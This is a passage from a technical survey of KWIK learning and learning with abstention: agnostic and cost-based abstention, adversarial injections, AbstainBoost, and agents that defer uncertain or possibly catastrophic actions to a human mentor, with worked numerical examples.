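Exceptions cover a hypothesis that is completely wrong on a few inputs, but a model of the physical world is more often slightly wrong everywhere. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) extends KWIK learning to this case. "Agnostic" means that the learner doesn't assume that its class contains the truth. According to *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021), the learner knows a number Δ such that some hypothesis in the class lies within Δ of the truth, and the learner's answers may be wrong by slightly more than 2Δ.

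For a finite class with noise-free labels, a small change to enumeration achieves this. The learner deletes a hypothesis only when its prediction differs from the label by more than Δ, so the nearby hypothesis always survives. If all the surviving predictions lie within 2Δ of one another, the learner answers with the midpoint of the highest and lowest. The midpoint is within Δ of the nearby hypothesis's prediction, which is within Δ of the truth. Otherwise, the learner abstains. No label can then be within Δ of both the highest and the lowest prediction, so the learner deletes at least one hypothesis. It therefore abstains at most |H| − 1 times, as before. The 2011 article by Li and colleagues also gives a bound of order |H| for finite classes.

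In general, a finite bound on abstentions requires allowing errors of up to 2Δ. Suppose Δ is 0.1 and the class has two hypotheses, one that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 0.2. If every label so far has been 0.1, both hypotheses remain possible, and the true value for a new input could be anything from −0.1 to 0.3. The learner therefore can't guarantee an error below 0.2. If it had to be more accurate, it would abstain, see another 0.1, and learn nothing that helps with the next input, so it could keep abstaining without limit.

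Szita and Szepesvári find that learning can be substantially slower than in the standard framework, even for simple problems. A linear function with one weight shows how. Suppose a sensor's reading is a fixed rate times an input x, where the rate is between 0 and 10 and x is between 0 and 1. If this relationship is exact, the learner can calculate the rate from one reading at any x above zero, so it abstains once.

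Now suppose the reading may deviate from the straight line by up to Δ = 0.1, and the learner's answers must be within 0.25 of the truth. A reading at a small x gives little information about the rate, because the possible deviation is large relative to the reading. After a label at one input, an adversary can force another abstention with any input more than one and a half times as large. The inputs 0.031, 0.047, 0.071 and so on up to 0.821 force nine abstentions instead of one. If the answers had to be within 2Δ = 0.2, any input larger than all the earlier ones would force an abstention, and the number of abstentions would be unlimited. The small allowance above 2Δ is therefore essential for bounding abstentions in infinite classes.

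Szita and Szepesvári show that an efficient agnostic KWIK learner still leads to an efficient reinforcement-learning algorithm. However, the agent can't become nearly optimal, because its model stays slightly wrong however much data it collects. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, errors in transition probabilities can grow a hundredfold over a plan. If the closest hypothesis is wrong by 0.01 and the learner's answers by 0.02, the plan could lose value on the order of 2, out of a maximum of 10.

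The learner also has to know Δ, just as the learner with exceptions has to know l. If Δ is set too small, the learner may delete the best hypothesis and then give confident wrong answers, as ordinary KWIK learners do when the truth lies outside the class. If Δ is set too large, its answers are less precise than they need to be.

### Putting a price on abstention

A different approach replaces the fixed limits with a loss for each abstention. In *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017), a mistake adds a loss of 1 and an abstention adds a fixed loss c, which is usually less than 1. The learner has K experts, each combining a predictor with a rule for when to abstain. The learner's regret is its expected total loss minus that of the best single expert in hindsight. No expert has to be right, so the truth may lie outside the class.

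The learner sees the true label only when it predicts, whereas a KWIK learner sees it only when it abstains. Cortes and colleagues have in mind cases such as a voice assistant that asks the user to rephrase a question. The assistant avoids a wrong reply but doesn't find out whether its reply would have been right. After an abstention, the learner knows only the loss of the experts that would also have abstained, which is c.

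Their algorithm, EXP3-ABS, gives each expert a weight and follows one at random, with better experts more likely. It corrects for missing information by scaling up the costs that it does see. If it had a one in four chance of seeing an expert's cost on some round, that cost counts four times. Even when an adversary picks the inputs and labels, its regret over T rounds is at most

√(2(c² + 1)T ln K).

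With 100 experts, c = 0.2 and a million rounds, the regret bound is about 3,100, or 0.3% of the number of rounds. The bound is much weaker for infinite families of experts. If the predictors and abstention rules can be any smooth functions of d inputs, it grows as T^((d+1)/(d+2)), plus a term for inputs near the best expert's boundary between predicting and abstaining. For ten inputs and a million rounds, the leading term is about 316,000.

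Low regret limits the total loss from mistakes and abstentions, but doesn't limit either one separately. Suppose a mistake counts as a loss of 1 and an abstention as 0.2, and the best of 100 experts errs on 5% of a million inputs and abstains on 10%. That expert's loss is 50,000 + 0.2 × 100,000 = 70,000, so the learner's expected loss is at most about 73,100. The learner could reach that total with 73,100 mistakes and no abstentions, or with 365,500 abstentions and no mistakes. To minimize its expected loss, it should also guess whenever the chance of an error is below 20%, which no KWIK learner may do.

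Gangrade and colleagues count mistakes and abstentions separately, so they don't need to weigh one against the other. They compare the learner with the classifier in a finite class that abstains least among those that make no mistakes over the run. Such a classifier always exists because the class includes one that always abstains. As in KWIK learning, the learner sees a label only when it abstains. One of their examples is a battery-powered device that can classify easy inputs itself and send hard ones to an accurate but resource-intensive model on a server.

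The learner keeps every classifier that it hasn't yet seen make a mistake. If all of them abstain on an input, it abstains too. Otherwise it abstains with a small probability p, and with probability 1 − p it gives one of the answers proposed by the remaining classifiers. The random abstentions serve as spot checks. A faulty classifier makes about 1/p mistakes on average before a check catches one, and the checks add at most about pT abstentions over T rounds.

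The choice of p determines the trade-off between mistakes and extra abstentions. If mistakes grow as T^μ, extra abstentions grow as T^(1−μ), ignoring logarithmic factors. With a million rounds, the leading terms are about 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 extra abstentions for μ = ½, and about 32 mistakes and 32,000 extra abstentions for μ = ¼. No learner can improve on both exponents, even when the inputs are random.

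The guarantee also has large constants. With ten classifiers, p = 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, it allows about 54,000 mistakes and 10,300 extra abstentions in a million rounds. But the average number of mistakes is at most about 1,000, because a faulty classifier makes only about 100 mistakes on average before it is eliminated.

If an adversary can keep mistakes growing with T, the learner can't know which of its answers are right. The classifier that always abstains never makes a mistake, so it always stays in the version space, and the classifiers there never all agree on a prediction. Every answer the learner gives is a guess, whereas a KWIK learner answers only when it has grounds to.

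Other work suggests that abstention makes it easier to compete with experts that can't abstain. Gangrade and colleagues report a 2020 result by Gergely Neu and Nikita Zhivotovskiy for a learner that sees every label and receives a reduced penalty for abstaining. Its regret relative to a classifier that always answers can stay bounded however long the run lasts. The learner's total loss can still keep growing if the classifier errs at a steady rate, because regret measures only how much the learner's loss exceeds the classifier's.

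Regret bounds of this kind let the number of abstentions grow without limit. If the best error-free classifier abstains on a fifth of the inputs, a learner that matches it sends a fifth of them to the server. This may be acceptable for a device, because the hard inputs are beyond its model. Unlimited abstention wouldn't work for the exploring agents of KWIK-Rmax, whose guarantee depends on a bounded number of abstentions. An agent that treats every unknown as a possible maximum reward would keep returning to the inputs that its class can never explain.

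## Inputs drawn at random, with or without an adversary's insertions

For thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1, an adversary can force unlimited abstentions by always asking about an input between the largest one labeled no and the smallest one labeled yes. Inputs drawn at random from a fixed distribution rarely land in that gap once the learner has a few labels. If the learner answers only when all thresholds consistent with the labels so far agree, it abstains at most about 29 times in a million inputs, on average.

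### Leaving one point out

The proof uses only the fact that independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same points is equally likely. After t inputs, the latest is therefore equally likely to be any of the t points. The chance that the learner abstained on it is the expected fraction of the t points whose labels the other t − 1 points don't determine.

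Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the five points are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. Without 0.8, the learner knows that 0.6 is a yes, so 0.8 must be a yes too. Without 0.6, the learner knows only that 0.3 is a no and 0.8 is a yes, so 0.6 could be either. Leaving out 0.3 makes it undecided too, but each of the other points is decided by the remaining four. At most two points can be undecided, one on each side of the threshold, so the learner abstains on the fifth input with probability at most 2/5 and on the thousandth with probability at most 2/1,000.

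The general argument replaces the number two with the class's star number s. If the other t − 1 points leave a point undecided, some hypothesis matches the target on all of them and differs at that point. The undecided points therefore form a star, and there are at most s of them. It follows that

P(abstain at step t) ≤ s/t,

and the expected number of abstentions over T steps is at most

s(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T) ≤ s(1 + ln T).

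The bound also covers a KWIK learner, because the labels it doesn't see would rule out no hypothesis.

With s = 2 and a million inputs, the sum is 28.8. Extending the run to a billion inputs adds about 14. The bound holds for any distribution, and the learner doesn't need to know which one it faces. But unlike a KWIK bound, it grows with the length of the run, and it limits only an average over random draws.

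### Older work on learners that never err

Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan studied such learners in 1988 under the name of reliable and useful learning. A reliable learner is never wrong when it answers, and a useful one seldom says "I don't know". In 2010, Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener analysed a version that trains on a batch of m random examples and then answers only where the consistent hypotheses agree. Balsubramani gives their bound for finite classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner abstains on at most a share

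(1/m)(ln 2 · min(|H|, |X|) + ln(1/δ))

of new inputs. For 1,024 hypotheses, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, that is 0.7%.

Hanneke, who introduced the star number with Yang in 2015, later showed that an error-free learner's share of abstentions is sure to shrink towards zero for every distribution if and only if the star number is finite.

Many simple classes fail this test. Suppose each hypothesis answers yes inside one interval of the line and no elsewhere, and the true interval is so short that the learner never sees a point from it. Whenever a new point arrives, the true interval could be a tiny one that contains it and none of the earlier points, so the learner abstains every time, even though always answering no would have produced no errors.

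El-Yaniv and Wiener found a similar failure for straight-line classifiers in the plane. Half of the data lie on one gently curved arc and half on another, and the arcs bulge towards each other. Points on one arc are labelled yes and points on the other no, so any line between the arcs classifies everything correctly. But for each new point, some line misclassifies it while classifying all the earlier points correctly. The error-free learner therefore abstains on every new input, however many it has seen.

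When all inputs are drawn at random, guessing is better than saying "I don't know". If the class has VC dimension d, a learner that always guesses can keep its expected number of mistakes over T inputs to about d log T. Guessing is risky only if an adversary can choose some of the inputs.

### Mixing in an adversary's inputs

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) proposed a model between fully random and fully adversarial inputs. An adversary first fixes a distribution and a target from the class. Each round then runs as follows.

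1. The adversary decides whether to inject an input of its own. It must decide before it sees the random input that would otherwise arrive.
2. If it injects, it may choose any input. If not, the input is clean, meaning that it comes from the distribution.
3. The learner predicts yes or no, or abstains. It never finds out which inputs were clean.
4. The learner sees the true label, whatever it did. The label is correct even for injected inputs.

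The learner's error is the number of wrong predictions on all inputs plus the number of abstentions on clean ones. Abstentions on injected inputs don't count. The adversary may inject any number of inputs, so a bound on this error has to hold even if most of the stream is injected.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give the example of a processor that guesses which way a program will branch and starts work before it knows. A wrong guess wastes computation. Waiting always reveals the right branch, but on ordinary programs it loses the time a correct guess would have saved. On a program written to fool the predictor, a processor that waits is no slower than one that never guesses.

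The error-free learner keeps its guarantee in this model. Injected inputs have correct labels, so they can only shrink the version space and leave fewer clean points undecided. On the i-th clean input, the learner abstains with probability at most s/i, even if the adversary adapts its injections to everything that has happened so far. For thresholds, the learner wrongly abstains at most about 29 times over a million inputs.

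If the star number is infinite, the learner has to risk some mistakes. Goel and colleagues illustrate this with a class whose hypotheses are positive on up to d intervals of the line. When a new point falls between two neighbouring labelled points, the learner predicts their label if they share one and abstains if they don't. Each mistake reveals a new interval or a gap that splits a known interval, so the learner makes at most d mistakes.

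Each interval has two ends, and each end can leave an undecided point on either side, so at most 4d clean points are undecided. By the leave-one-out argument, the expected number of wrongful abstentions is then at most 4d(1 + ln T). Goel and colleagues give 2d log T, which is too low by this count. For two intervals and a million inputs, the learner makes at most two mistakes and is expected to abstain wrongfully at most about 115 times. An error-free learner that has found only one of the intervals abstains on nearly every input whose label is no.

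### A learner that knows the distribution

A learner for any class of finite VC dimension d needs a general measure of its remaining uncertainty. A version space shatters a set of points if it contains a hypothesis for every combination of labels on them. Let ρₖ be the probability that the current version space shatters k random inputs. For k = 1, this is the probability that the surviving hypotheses disagree on a random input. The learner can compute these probabilities only if it knows the input distribution.

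Goel and colleagues' learner reduces these probabilities one at a time, starting with ρ_d. It makes on the order of d² log T mistakes and at most 6d expected wrongful abstentions. Blanchard and colleagues combine all the probabilities into one score,

Θ = 1 + βρ₁ + β²ρ₂ + … + βᵈρ_d,

where β is a number that the learner's designer chooses. For each input, the learner computes the score that would remain after a yes and after a no. If both are above three quarters of the current score, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the higher score.

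A mistake leaves the lower score, which is at most three quarters of the old one. The score starts at (1 + β)ᵈ or less and can't fall below 1, so the number of mistakes is at most

d · ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3).

The learner abstains only if both scores stay high, which requires the new input to form unusually many shattered sets with other random points. A clean input does so with probability at most 2/β, so the expected number of wrongful abstentions is at most 2T/β.

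For thresholds with inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, ρ₁ is the length g of the gap between the largest input known to be a no and the smallest known to be a yes, so the score is 1 + βg. If β is a million, the rule never abstains while the gap is longer than a millionth. The learner guesses the label that would leave the longer part of the gap. An adversary can make every guess wrong, but each mistake at least halves the gap, so after 20 mistakes it is shorter than a millionth. After that, the learner can make at most two more mistakes and otherwise abstains inside the gap. Abstaining on injected inputs isn't penalized, and clean inputs almost never fall in the gap.

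For a class of VC dimension 10 and a million inputs, setting β to a million gives at most 480 mistakes and two expected wrongful abstentions. The earlier bound of d² log T is about 1,400 mistakes. With β at 100 million, the learner may make up to 640 mistakes, but the chance that it wrongly abstains even once is at most 2%.

### The price of not knowing the distribution

The error-free learner for thresholds needs no knowledge of the distribution, but some classes of VC dimension 1 are much harder to learn without it. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that for one such class, every learner that doesn't know the distribution has an expected error of at least the order of √T. A learner that knew it could keep the error to about log T.

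Their proof uses a tree in which every node has many children. The target function labels the nodes on a hidden path down from the root yes and all others no. Suppose each node has 1,000 children, and a million rounds are split into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. In each block, the inputs are drawn at random from the children of the current node on the path, and exactly one of those children is a yes. The next block moves one step down the path. One block, chosen at random, contains the clean inputs, and the adversary injected all the others in advance.

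The learner can't tell which block is clean, because they all look alike. If it sees a new child before the yes has turned up and predicts no, it is wrong with probability at least 1/1,000. If it abstains instead, there is a 1/1,000 chance that the block is clean and the abstention counts. Each such round adds at least 1/1,000 to the expected error, and an average block has about 430 of them. Over 1,000 blocks, every learner has an expected error of more than 400. Once the learner finds the yes, it knows all the labels in that block, but this doesn't help it with the next one.

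*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) proves a trade-off between mistakes and wrongful abstentions. For a class of VC dimension 1 and any α between 0 and 1, an adversary can force the learner to have either at least T^α/32 expected mistakes or at least T^(1−α)/2 expected wrongful abstentions over T rounds. For a million rounds and α = ¼, a learner with fewer than about one expected mistake must have at least about 15,800 expected wrongful abstentions.

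### AbstainBoost

In 2023, Goel and colleagues proved upper bounds for an unknown distribution only for classes of VC dimension 1 and for axis-aligned rectangles. Both bounds grow as √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Edelman and Goel added straight-line classifiers in the plane, with a combined error of order T^(2/3). Their learner predicts only when a mistake is guaranteed to reduce a measure of the remaining uncertainty by a set amount. Their method gives no bound for linear classifiers in three or more dimensions.

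Yu and Blanchard's algorithm, AbstainBoost, works for every class of finite VC dimension d if the adversary is oblivious. It builds on the fact that a learner can estimate the shattering probabilities from a sample of clean inputs, without knowing the whole distribution. If the learner had a clean sample of about d²/ε inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors, it could limit its mistakes to about d² log(1/ε) and wrongly abstain on a share of inputs proportional to ε.

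Since the learner can't tell which inputs are clean, AbstainBoost runs one candidate learner for every set of rounds up to a certain size. Each candidate assumes that the rounds in its set were clean. This assumption is correct for at least one candidate, and that candidate makes few mistakes.

The algorithm then has to do nearly as well as the good candidate without knowing which one it is. It drops any candidate that exceeds the permitted number of mistakes, so a remaining candidate that has made many predictions must have been right on most of them. The algorithm therefore ignores each candidate's early predictions. It takes a majority vote when enough candidates still give a prediction and abstains otherwise. It repeats this procedure in several layers.

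For any α up to ⅓, AbstainBoost makes on the order of T^(3α) mistakes and d²T^(1−α) wrongful abstentions over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. At α = ¼, both grow as T^(3/4), which is about 32,000 for a million rounds, but the figure for abstentions must also be multiplied by d².

An adaptive adversary can choose inputs that exploit errors in the estimates, so the guarantee against one needs an extra condition on the class, which linear classifiers meet. For linear classifiers in p dimensions, the number of wrongful abstentions is of order p^4.67 · T^(1−α). With ten dimensions and α = ¼, this is smaller than T only when T exceeds about 5 × 10¹⁸ rounds, even without the logarithmic factors, so on shorter runs the guarantee is no better than that of a learner that always abstains.

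AbstainBoost is also far too slow to use. With a thousand rounds and sets of only ten, there would be about 3 × 10²⁶ candidates, because each set needs a separate candidate for every possible labelling. The result does show that a learner can succeed without knowing the distribution.

### The best possible trade-off

Blanchard and colleagues closed the gap between these bounds for oblivious adversaries. For any 0 ≤ α < 1, their learner makes on the order of T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) wrongful abstentions. They also prove that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor for every class of VC dimension d. Balancing the two kinds of error makes each of order √(dT).

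Their learner doesn't estimate probabilities from the history, because an adversary can distort any such estimate. Suppose the learner estimated ρ₁ as the share of past inputs that the others leave undecided. The adversary could inject a thousand copies of one input. The other copies would decide each one, so the estimate would fall even though the learner had learned nothing about clean inputs.

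The learner instead sums over the undecided sets of past rounds, without dividing by the length of the history. A set is undecided if the labels of all the other rounds leave every labeling of it possible. Each undecided set of size k adds βᵏ to the total, where β is now a small number. The learner abstains if the total would stay above three quarters of its current value whichever label the current input has, as in the version for a known distribution.

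Each round multiplies the total by at most 1 + β, and each mistake cuts it by at least a quarter. The total never falls below 1, so the number of mistakes in T rounds is at most about βT/ln(4/3) when β is small.

The bound on abstentions follows from the same leave-one-out argument, with about 2d/β in place of s. At most about 2d/β of the past inputs would have made the learner abstain if they had come last, so the learner abstains on the i-th clean input with probability at most about 2d/(βi). Summing these probabilities gives a bound of order (d/β) log T. Changing the score to give more weight to older rounds removes the logarithm.

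The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate, but their constants differ widely. For d = 10 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, √(dT) is about 3,200. With β = √(d/T), the simpler score guarantees at most about 10,900 mistakes and 38,700 expected wrongful abstentions. The lower bound is √(dT)/1,024, or about three errors.

The leave-one-out step requires the injected inputs to stay the same when the clean ones are reordered. An adaptive adversary can violate this condition because its injections may depend on which clean inputs have already appeared. For such adversaries, Blanchard and colleagues return to candidate learners, which they describe and combine more efficiently, and again need an extra condition on the class. It is still unknown whether every class of finite VC dimension has a useful bound against adaptive injections.

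| Class and adversary | Must the learner know the distribution? | Mistakes | Expected abstentions on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star number s, adaptive | No | 0 | At most s(1 + ln T) |
| VC dimension d, adaptive | Yes | At most d ln(1 + T)/ln(4/3) | At most 2 |
| VC dimension d, oblivious | No | Order T^α | Order dT^(1−α) |
| Linear classifiers in p dimensions, adaptive | No | Order T^α + p⁵ log⁵ T | Order p⁵T^(1−α) log⁵ T |

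The only entries that don't grow with T are the zero and the limit of two wrongful abstentions, and the number of mistakes made by the learner with that limit still grows with log T.

The learners in the last three rows also depend on seeing the label when they err. Papers by Yu and Blanchard and by Blanchard and colleagues show that hiding the labels after abstentions barely changes their bounds for an unknown distribution. But under KWIK feedback, a learner doesn't see the correct label after a wrong guess, so only the error-free learner in the first row keeps its guarantee.

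## Sending the unknown cases to a human mentor

An agent that could fall down the stairs needs a way to learn about stairs without trying them. It can ask a mentor, meaning a person or a trusted system. Whenever the KWIK learner outputs "I don't know", the agent asks the mentor and uses the reply as the label. The KWIK bound then limits the total number of questions the agent ever asks.

Suppose an office agent handles expense claims of 1 to 1,000 euros. A manager pays every claim below some limit and refuses the rest, but the agent doesn't know the limit. To avoid ever making an error, the agent may have to send the manager 1,000 claims, after which it can decide every claim itself. If the claims arrive at random, it sends the manager at most about 29 of the first million on average.

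This agent learns what the manager would decide, not whether a claim is honest. Most work on mentors also treats the mentor's policy as the function to be learned.

A KWIK bound doesn't limit when questions arise, so the mentor has to remain available even if the agent hasn't asked anything for years.

### Exploring the unknown or asking about it

The same KWIK learner can be used by one agent to explore and by another to ask for help. KWIK-Rmax assigns the maximum reward to every action on which the learner abstains, so its plans lead towards those actions. A deferring agent stops and asks a human mentor instead. If the learner abstains on "step forward at the edge of the stairs", KWIK-Rmax has a reason to step forward, while the deferring agent waits for an answer.

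*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small example of why an agent can't always manage alone. In one environment, action a gives a reward of 1 on every step, while action b leads to a state that gives 0 forever. In the other environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has no safe way to find out. If it tries a first with probability p, it gets trapped in the zero-reward state with probability p in one environment and 1 − p in the other, so its chance of getting trapped is at least 50% in at least one of them.

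Guarantees for exploring agents usually avoid this problem by assuming that no state is a trap or that the environment resets. Some guarantees count only the losses an agent could still have avoided after its earlier errors. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed to meet such guarantees in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

Deferring to a mentor also has drawbacks, because the mentor's time is limited and an agent that asks about everything never does better than the mentor. Many unknowns, such as how often a gripper drops a block, are harmless, and an agent can investigate those itself.

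### Learning from a teacher's demonstrations

In 2010, Thomas Walsh, Kaushik Subramanian, Michael Littman and Carlos Diuk proposed a form of apprenticeship learning in "Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes". After the agent acts for an episode, a teacher may demonstrate its own policy from the same starting state, and the agent sees every transition and reward.

Demonstrations make some very hard problems easy. An agent may need about a million attempts to open a combination lock with 20 switches, but a teacher can show it the combination in one demonstration. The agent's learner then needs only a mistake bound, because the demonstration supplies the example that the agent would have had no reason to look for. The 2010 theorem uses a version of the mistake bound for noisy labels to limit the number of episodes in which the agent does significantly worse than the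 teacher.

The disadvantage is that the teacher has to demonstrate things the agent could easily learn alone. In an ordinary finite MDP, an agent with a mistake-bound learner never explores, so the number of demonstrations it needs grows with the number of state-action pairs, whereas a KWIK-Rmax agent would need none.

A year later, Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison combined the two approaches in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*. Their learner may abstain a limited number of times and make a limited number of mistakes, as in the work of Sayedi and colleagues. The agent explores wherever the learner abstains and trusts the learner's predictions elsewhere. The teacher's demonstrations correct wrong predictions.

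Before each episode, the agent announces how much reward it expects to earn. The teacher gives a demonstration only if this figure is too low. Suppose the teacher's policy earns 10, and the agent may fall short of that by 1. With the simplest setting, the teacher steps in if the agent expects less than 9.5. If the agent expects 9.5 or more, there are two possibilities:

- The forecast is accurate to within 0.5, so the agent earns at least 9.
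- The forecast is further off, so the episode itself gives the agent data that its model didn't predict.

The number of demonstrations then depends only on the learner's pessimistic mistakes, which make a policy look worse than it is. Abstentions don't add demonstrations, because the agent treats whatever it doesn't know as rewarding.

Without the announcement, the teacher would also step in while the agent was usefully exploring. In Walsh and colleagues' example, an action works if at least one of several conditions holds. The agent assumes by default that the action will work, so it learns only from failures and gains nothing from a teacher's successful demonstrations. A teacher that saw the agent failing would still keep providing them.

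If the agent can't announce its expectations, the teacher can instead watch a number of episodes from the same start and estimate how well the agent does. The teacher has to watch long enough for the agent to finish whatever exploring it can do efficiently, so the agent may wait much longer for help.

### What the apprentices learned in experiments

Walsh and colleagues compared three agents, one with only a KWIK learner, one with only a mistake-bound learner, and one with the combined learner. They first tested the agents in a simulated world where blocks had to be stacked. The agents could pick up and put down blocks with a reliable action, which worked 80% of the time, or an unreliable one, which worked 20%. The agents had to learn these probabilities and the conditions under which each action was possible. These conditions were conjunctions of three or four facts, which are hard to find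 by exploration.

| Agent | Blocks world |
|---|---|
| KWIK only | Always expected a high reward, so it never got a demonstration; spent exponentially long looking for the conditions |
| Mistake-bound only | Learned the conditions from the first demonstration, but needed several more to learn the probabilities |
| Combined | Learned the conditions from one demonstration and the probabilities by itself |

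The combined agent also learned the probabilities faster than the mistake-bound agent, because it tried the actions it knew least about. In 30 trials, it got a further demonstration in only two cases, both because of unlucky samples.

In the second test, a hunter moved along a row of five locations. It lost 5 points while a monster was alive and gained 2 for picking a berry. The teacher hunted optimally but ignored the berries. The mistake-bound agent learned to hunt and rarely picked berries, while the KWIK agent spent most of its time on fruitless exploration. The combined agent discovered the berries, concluded that it couldn't earn more than they offered, and announced that it expected a low reward. The teacher then demonstrated how to hunt, mostly between episodes 2 and 10. The agent ended up both hunting and picking berries, which made it better than its teacher. Its average cumulative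 reward overtook the mistake-bound agent's between episodes 5 and 10.

The result depends on Walsh and colleagues choosing by hand which type of learner handles each part of the problem. In the hunting task, they gave the agent a KWIK learner for the rewards and a mistake-bound learner for the movements of the monster and the hunter. An agent in an unfamiliar world would need some other way to tell which parts it could safely explore.

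Their protocol also assumes that exploring is harmless. The teacher steps in when the agent expects too little reward and lets an overconfident agent learn from its own mistakes. This saves the teacher's time in a blocks world, but an agent that wrongly expects to survive the stairs would get no help.

### A proposal from AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have considered KWIK learning for cases where a single wrong prediction could be catastrophic. *Reliable prediction*, a short page by jessicat (2016), describes a hypothetical system that is powerful but not very reliable and predicts how a person would answer yes/no questions. The aim is to use its predictions only when they are reliable and to ask the person otherwise. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) discusses the related problem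 of identifying ambiguous cases.

The page's example has 100 experts, one of which makes good predictions. The learner treats them much like the forecasters in the meteorologists problem, except that it asks the human mentor whenever the experts that have done well so far disagree by more than ε.

With 100 fixed experts, 99 questions are enough if each answer proves at least one expert wrong. If the experts can only give probabilities, the noisy union rule can require about 3.9 million questions in the worst case, with ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure.

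The same page describes a problem with active learning, in which the learner chooses its own questions. A learner that looks for the most ambiguous question may ask a strange one that no one would ever need answered. A KWIK learner avoids this problem because it asks only about cases that arise.

The main theoretical objection to KWIK learning is that bounds are hard to prove for anything more complicated than a small finite set of experts or a class of linear predictors, and a human mentor's answers are unlikely to fit either description.

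### Delegating when an action might be a trap

In Kosoy's algorithm, the agent can choose ⊥ to delegate the next action to an advisor, and it then sees the action and its result. In any state, the advisor must avoid actions that permanently reduce the achievable reward, and it must take an optimal action with at least some minimum probability. It may otherwise act badly, for example by choosing at random among safe actions.

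The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the advisor's habits, and one of them is true. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent takes it, since the advisor never enters a trap and the action therefore can't lead into one. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor.

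The rule resembles enumeration, but the hypotheses have to agree only that an action is safe. The agent can do better than its advisor, because it uses the advisor to learn which actions are safe and then chooses the best of them.

The bounds depend on the agent's planning horizon, roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. With high probability, the number of delegations over an infinite run grows no faster than the fourth root of the horizon, so increasing the horizon from 10,000 steps to 100 million multiplies the limit by ten. The agent's regret, as a share of the highest possible reward, shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the horizon.

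The number of hypotheses matters far more. With 100 hypotheses, ten actions and an advisor that acts optimally at least 10% of the time, the regret bound is vacuous until the horizon exceeds about 9 × 10¹³ steps, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1. With two hypotheses, about 900 steps are enough.

### Assuming the worst about what has never happened

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, replace the finite list with a countable, possibly infinite set of world-models. Their agent also considers a countable set of mentor policies. The true world-model and the mentor's actual policy must be in these sets. What happens next may depend on the whole history, so no state has to recur.

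The agent gives each world-model a probability and updates it as evidence arrives. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 99%, then follows the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models. It defers to the mentor with a probability that rises with how much more reward the mentor might be able to get, and it always defers if every policy could lead to zero reward.

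Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause any event that has never happened before. Suppose nobody has ever wiped the company's archive. One of the agent's world-models matches the real world exactly until someone wipes the archive, after which the reward is zero forever. While the archive exists, no evidence can favor the true model over this one. If β is high enough, this model stays in the agent's set, and any plan that wipes the archive has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then either chooses another plan or defers to the mentor.

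The model with the doomed archive is like the rival hypotheses in the definition of K(H), which force a KWIK learner to abstain. Here it prevents the agent from acting, even if the programmers never thought of the archive.

The chance that the agent causes such an event itself is at most

(1 − β)/(c · w),

where w is the initial probability of the true model and c is the doomed model's initial probability as a fraction of w. If w is 0.001 and c is 0.01, keeping this chance below 1% requires β = 0.9999999. The agent must also have enough computing power to represent the event, so the theorem covers only events below a chosen level of complexity.

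The guarantee applies to good events as well as bad ones, so an agent this cautious won't do something wonderful unless the mentor has done it first. It can still outperform the mentor using familiar actions. For example, if the mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, and one gives twice the reward of the other, the agent ends up choosing the better action more often than the mentor does.

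In the long run, the agent earns at least as much as its mentor, and the probability that it asks on a given step falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter give no rate for either result. The agent could still ask infinitely many questions. If it asked with probability 1/t on step t, for example, it would ask about 14 questions in the first million steps but never stop asking. The agent also needs far too much computation to be practical unless its set of models is very simple.

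### Imitating the mentor

An agent that only has to copy its mentor doesn't need to model the world. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) give such an imitator a countable set of policies that includes the mentor's. The imitator keeps the policies that are plausible given the mentor's choices so far. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible policy assigns to it, and asks the mentor with the remaining probability.

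Suppose two policies are still plausible. One goes left with probability 0.7 and right with 0.3, and the other goes left with 0.4 and right with 0.6. The imitator goes left with probability 0.4, goes right with 0.3 and asks the mentor with 0.3. If the two policies agreed exactly, it would never ask. A KWIK learner would answer if the policies were within ε of each other and abstain otherwise, while the imitator's probability of asking is proportional to the disagreement.

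Cohen and colleagues bound the sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities over an infinite run, which still allows infinitely many questions. If the asking probability on step t were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the agent would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and keep asking after that. Their bound implies that the expected number of questions in T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3).

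They also prove that events that would be very unlikely under the mentor stay unlikely under the imitator. The proof requires no resets and no limit on how bad an event can be. Earlier theory of imitation assumed that the environment restarts, as if a driving agent got a new car after every crash.

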